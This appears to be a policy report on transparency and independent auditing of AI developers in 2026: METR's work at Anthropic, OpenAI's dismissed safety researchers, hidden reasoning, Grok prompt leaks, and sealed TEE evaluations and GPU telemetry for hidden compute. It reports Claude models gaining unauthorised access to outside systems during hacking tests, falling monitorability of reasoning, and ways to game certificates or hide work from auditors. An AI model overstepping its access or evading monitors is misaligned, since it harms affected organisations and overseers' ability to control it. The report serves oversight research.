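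Preparing for METR also helped Anthropic find a problem. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that it came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. METR's staff didn't find the fourth case themselves, but its discovery supports the argument that fewer problems are missed when more people look.

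### A finding without most of its evidence

In its next study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what Kokotajlo feared a company would keep secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

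METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its conclusion but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But clearly describing some of the redactions would have revealed the information Anthropic wanted to hide.

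Readers can check part of the estimate. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These results range from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling, so the hidden evidence could matter a lot. But it might not settle the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

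A smaller omission is harder to defend. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

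The public statement may well have been true. But the doubt it left out doesn't describe a training method, and it's hard to see how a competitor could have used it. That doubt would have mattered to the public, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR did agree that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

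On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for science and technology, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. The company refused to give him the full report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calls the redacted material highly commercially sensitive but accepts that removing it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

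Byrne's request answers Anthropic's stated objection, provided the committee can keep the copy secret. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a parliamentary office is probably easier to break into than an AI company. The two sides could try to solve that security problem, but White's letter mainly cites competition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything, saying that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A developer that believes its rivals are less careful can regard slowing them down as a safety measure. It also makes money by staying ahead, so outsiders can't tell from a redaction which motive counted for more.

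### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that the researchers allege OpenAI's reasons were pretexts.

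Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

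The other two cases seem different. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for this access to be removed, but IT failed to remove it, and she then accidentally opened a sensitive email, which she reported within minutes.

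These accounts only partly conflict with OpenAI's. Someone can share information in good faith and still break a rule, and a company that had just let outsiders investigate a serious failure had good reason to care what information got out. But OpenAI calls the policies clear, while the researchers describe rules that were changing as they worked. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies with their dates, which shouldn't reveal anything sensitive. The messages to METR would be harder to publish, but someone both sides trust could read them.

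The dismissals could deter other staff from talking to METR even if all three were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues say they fear this has already begun, but they don't measure it. They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Precise rules would also help security, because staff could follow them more reliably if they didn't have to guess what they were.

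### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the main ways to find out whether a model is cheating or planning something its users wouldn't want. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its own plans to monitor the reasoning. The last is a safety argument, because if OpenAI trained the model to make its reasoning presentable to customers, the model might learn to leave out whatever a monitor most needs to see.

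AI companies also have a real competitive reason to hide their models' reasoning. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions and the reasoning Google's Gemini wrote for them, which was then visible to users. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. That May, Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries.

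Hiding a model's reasoning from competitors also hides it from independent researchers. In 2024, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had tried to get the o1 model to reveal its reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the warning hindered his safety research. Outsiders can study open models instead, but those may behave differently from the closed models that most people use.

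This matters more as reasoning gets harder to monitor. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, Korbak had helped investigate why the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra-class models had dropped. Someone who sees only summaries would struggle to measure such a drop and has to rely on the company to report it.

OpenAI could give the full text to a few trusted researchers. A company might hesitate to do this because the Stanford experiment suggests that 1,000 examples are enough to help a competitor, and a serious safety study could easily need that many. But the experiment started with a capable model and used relatively simple questions, so 1,000 examples wouldn't be enough to copy everything a leading model can do.

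### Leaks in place of disclosure

The public sometimes learns by accident what companies don't disclose. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok's visible reasoning had mentioned the instruction. xAI blamed an employee who had added it without approval, and removed it. The public learned that someone had tilted the chatbot's answers in favour of its owner, and the exposure did no obvious harm. It was hardly a leak in the usual sense, because xAI said that it didn't try to protect its prompts.

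Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and this time started publishing its prompts. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could look up the prompt and find a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI's explanation also involved outdated code, which outsiders couldn't examine, but they still learned more from the published prompt in a few hours than they could have by waiting for another accident.

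In 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, publicly attacked the bill, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length and accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The leak started a useful argument, which Anthropic could have started itself by publishing the draft, since it contained no obvious security secrets.

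Other leaks can damage the work of people trying to make AI safer. Before the dismissals, The Information published an article about supposed new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. That is plausible, since competitors are less likely to discuss their plans with each other if those plans may appear in the press. The public did learn from the article that such designs might be coming, but had no way to check it.

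The information most likely to leak is whatever is easiest to extract. Anyone can ask a chatbot for its system prompt, while only a few employees may know what a company's best internal model did last month. Leaks also become rarer as security improves, so if the public depends on them, it will learn less.

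## Can auditors be let in without letting the secrets out?

An auditor can now run secret questions on a developer's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Two outside organisations did this with one of Google's models in 2026, using confidential hardware. The method works for prepared tests that end in a score. Auditors still need access to staff and records, and perhaps measurements of the chips, to find out how well a company monitors its models or whether it is running one it hasn't disclosed.

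### One test, two secrets

Suppose a government institute has written 500 questions to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Either the developer gives the institute a copy of the model and risks leaking it, or the institute sends its questions to the developer's servers and risks leaking them. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without handing it over, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that every earlier evaluation required one side to take such a risk.

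Developers of closed models won't give away the weights, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that they may want to withhold them even from some of their own staff.

The institute has good reasons to protect its questions too. If the developer saw them, it could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would no longer mean much. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has seen the exam paper. A set of questions that reliably gets weapons advice out of models would also be dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

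Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on promises not to log their questions. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on those questions.

### Four ways to let an auditor in

Most auditors of AI models send questions and read the answers, as any customer can. Researchers call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or token probabilities. White-box access includes the weights and all the internal values.

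In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access lets auditors attack a model more effectively, study how it works and retrain it to see what it could do. They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and internal test results. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access.

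What an auditor can find also depends on where the work takes place.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Dangerous answers that ordinary questioning brings out | The test questions |
| Developer's premises | Undisclosed incidents, gaps between policy and practice, what a model does without its safeguards | The developer's methods, and often the questions |
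| Remote access to a locked-down system | Answers to approved queries about private data or models | Whatever the approved results reveal, and the auditor's code |
| Sealed computation | Scores on a prepared test | The score, or both sides' secrets if the hardware or software fails |

Auditors who use a public interface face some of the same problems as customers. Brundage and colleagues mention strict limits on requests, models that change during a test, and providers that switch to a compressed or weaker model when they are busy.

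An auditor working on the developer's premises can follow a hunch or ask an engineer about a gap in a log. METR worked this way at Anthropic in 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The developer can also make auditors use monitored computers, but it can't control what they remember. An auditor who works for several developers could carry a valuable idea from one to another.

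With remote access, the auditor writes a program using made-up data in the same format as the real data. The owner approves the program, runs it on the real data and returns the result. EleutherAI describes an outside evaluation that used OpenMined's PySyft software to look for harmful material in a language model's private training data. The approach started with social media, and in 2023, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), outside researchers used it to study data from the French video platform Dailymotion. Each result reveals a little about the data, so the owner has to limit what the auditor may ask.

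In sealed computation, the model and the test meet inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither side can look into.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which express how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden models |
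| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for things they can't test. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its written rules with what staff say happens. Level 4 should be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival states. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 4 infeasible and level 3 very difficult at best. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

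They also warn against judging a company by its best-behaved product. A thorough audit of a public chatbot can be accurate and still miss a riskier model the company uses internally, like the research model OpenAI blamed for most of the attack on Hugging Face. Sealed computation doesn't help with this, because the company chooses which model to put in.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a sealed test whose result anyone can check later. It works like this:

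1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions. The developer sees neither.
2. A TEE starts up, and its hardware signs an attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor each check it. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the program and the questions.
4. The program tests the model inside a sandbox, a compartment that keeps both sides' code from interfering with the rest of the system. It produces a single overall score.
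5. The hardware signs a second statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The TEE publishes this in a public log and shuts down.

The log contains no questions, answers or weights. (In the paper's listing of the protocol, the hardware signs the hashes but not the score. This is presumably a slip, since someone could swap an unsigned score.)

When a customer later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model, checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and attaches a signed statement to the answer. The hospital that bought access to a tested model could use the statement to confirm that the answers its doctors receive come from that model.

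Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (toxic answers). They used a TEE from Amazon that had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight.

| | Compressed model in the TEE | 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
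| Speed | 1.84 tokens a second | 202 tokens a second |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without the TEE. With the TEE, the cost was about 48 times that of a GPU ($5.80 versus $0.12). Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce this to as little as five times. Others have since measured slowdowns of 1% to 3% on such GPUs, which suggests that the cost could fall much further.

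The score applies only to the compressed model. In an optional first step, the TEE compresses the full model and certifies that the compressed model came from it. The developer can then offer the full model and cite the score as an approximation. It is still unclear how good that approximation is, because the certificate covers the compressed model's origin, not its behaviour.

A developer and an auditor who don't want to rely on one chip maker could run the test on hardware from several. If each of three platforms independently had a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that someone could forge all three certificates would be only 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But each platform would hold a copy of the model and the questions, so the chance that at least one could leak them would rise from 5% to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

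### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined rehearsed a sealed test on GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, using five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were already public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and most of the rest went on writing the program and getting both sides to approve it.

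Approval is essential in this design because the program has access to both secrets and could print out the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) makes the related point that a TEE doesn't keep two parties' secrets from each other without further procedures. Schnabl and colleagues can avoid showing the developer the program because they let out only a single score, which is far too small to contain a model.

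The first tests with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered the trusted execution environment (TEE), and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its results. Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

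The TEE was in Google's own cloud, so the testers still had to trust Google not to physically tamper with the machines. A cloud company with no stake in the result could host the test instead. Larger models would be harder to test this way because they need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model.

NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

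### A perfect score that proves little

A genuine certificate may be weak evidence of a model's safety, as the ToxicChat benchmark illustrates. About 1.78% of its messages are jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its rules, so a sample of 500 contains about nine. If a model resists all nine and gives no other toxic answers, the hardware certifies a perfect score.

If a quarter of all jailbreak attempts succeed against a model, it still has a 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, chance of passing a test of nine jailbreak attempts. If its developer tested 20 slightly different versions, each equally weak, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − (1 − 0.075)²⁰, or about 79%. The developer could then advertise the version that passed with an accurate certificate, even though a quarter of jailbreak attempts would still succeed against it.

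A public log of all the tests would expose the other 19 attempts, but only if the company running the machine couldn't stop results from reaching the log. Schnabl and colleagues don't analyse attacks that block communication. Better tests would help more, and a sealed test has an advantage here because an institute can safely reuse its best questions.

### Certificates for training and for safety filters

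*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the same hardware to certify that a particular operation produced specific outputs from specific inputs, running approved software on a genuine Intel processor and NVIDIA GPU. The operation could be training, fine-tuning, compression, a benchmark or a chat session. With a certificate for every step, an auditor could trace a released model back to its training data without seeing the data.

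Training data may not fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter it. Software also reads the records in random order, while an ordinary hash depends on their order. PAL\*M therefore uses a hash that combines each record's fingerprint in a way that ignores order. In a simplified version, records with the fingerprints 12, 7 and 30 give a total of 49 in any order, and changing one record changes the total. The real method uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly find other records with the same total.

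Common operations took less than 11% longer with PAL\*M. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't claim that it protects against side-channel or physical attacks. A certificate can't show that the training data were harmless, so someone the auditor trusts has to examine the dataset and publish its hash.

Proof-of-guardrail certifies that a published safety filter, or guardrail, ran when an AI agent produced a particular response. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put the filter and a program that controls the agent inside a TEE. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private. For each request, the hardware signs a hash of the input and the response, together with the measurement of the published code. When the researchers altered the filter's code, the certificate or the response, users' checks detected the change every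 time. Running inside the TEE made responses 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, though this was 18.5 times the price of a basic one.

One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, so an unsafe response could pass the filter and still carry a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also practise on the published filter until they found a way past it. In this set-up, the filter's model ran outside the TEE, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter. The certificate shows that the program requested a verdict, but the user has to trust outside companies to have run the right model. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

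### Looking for undeclared work

A company could present flawless certificates for one model while secretly training another. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the company hid 1% of this capacity, it would have

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷

operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. Gloria Z wrote the piece during a MIRI fellowship, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

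An auditor could look for hidden work using the kind of signal that usually helps spies, such as the delays in the SparLeak attack. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, turn this around. The auditor sends the GPU a task and times the reply, and a late reply suggests that the chip was busy with something else. They designed four kinds of task:

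| Task | What a late reply suggests |
|---|---|
| Try inputs until the hash of one falls below a target | Other work is using the chip's parallel processors |
| Carry out a long chain of steps that can't run in parallel | Something interrupted the chip |
| Multiply large random matrices | The parts that do most AI arithmetic are busy |
| Hash data that should be in the GPU's own memory | The data are elsewhere, perhaps because another model fills the memory |

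The auditor doesn't have to trust the machine's owner, its software or the GPU's built-in counters. Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks alongside realistic work, such as a language model answering requests, and found that the delays revealed meaningful patterns of use. They describe the measurements as indicators rather than proof.

Small amounts of hidden work would be hard to detect with the first task, because solving it takes luck. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation is as large as the mean. If a company secretly uses a share *s* of the chip, solving takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long on average. To detect this with a 1% chance of error in each direction, the auditor needs about

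n = [2.33 × (2 − s) / s]²

tasks. That is about 2,000 if the company hides 10% of the chip's capacity, and 215,000 if it hides 1%. At ten seconds each, 215,000 tasks would occupy the chip for 25 days. Matrix multiplication takes nearly the same time on every run, so it needs far fewer repetitions.

A company could also pause its hidden work whenever a task arrives. The memory task makes this harder, since the company would have to move the hidden model out of memory and back each time. The company could instead pass the task to a faster chip nearby. None of these tasks can reveal a GPU the auditor doesn't know about. Gloria Z suggests comparing several kinds of evidence, including a data centre's power use and network traffic, because a cheat would have to keep all of them consistent.

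The measurements can threaten privacy too. Detailed readings from a processor's performance counters have exposed secrets inside TEEs, whereas the time a GPU takes to multiply two random matrices reveals almost nothing about anyone's conversation. An auditor should therefore collect only coarse readings.

### Monitoring without reading the chats

Monitoring AI use for dangerous behaviour could easily become mass surveillance. Gloria Z calls the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways that governance could fail, but argues that monitoring doesn't require anyone to read people's chats. The rules could instead require every request to pass through safety filters inside a TEE, with the hardware certifying that the filters ran. A second private system would decide what to do about flagged requests. Auditors would check the software and its certificates without seeing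 the conversations.

This would protect people from a curious employee or auditor, but not from bad rules, because the hardware would certify a filter that reports political dissent just as it would one that reports bomb-making. People could object to the rules only if the filters were public, but then anyone could practise getting past a copy of them, as with proof-of-guardrail.

Gloria Z is most worried about having to trust the chip makers, since a government is unlikely to accept certificates that depend entirely on companies in a rival country. Open chip designs would let both countries look for flaws and hidden features, but the designs wouldn't show whether someone at the factory had kept a copy of the signing keys and could forge certificates.
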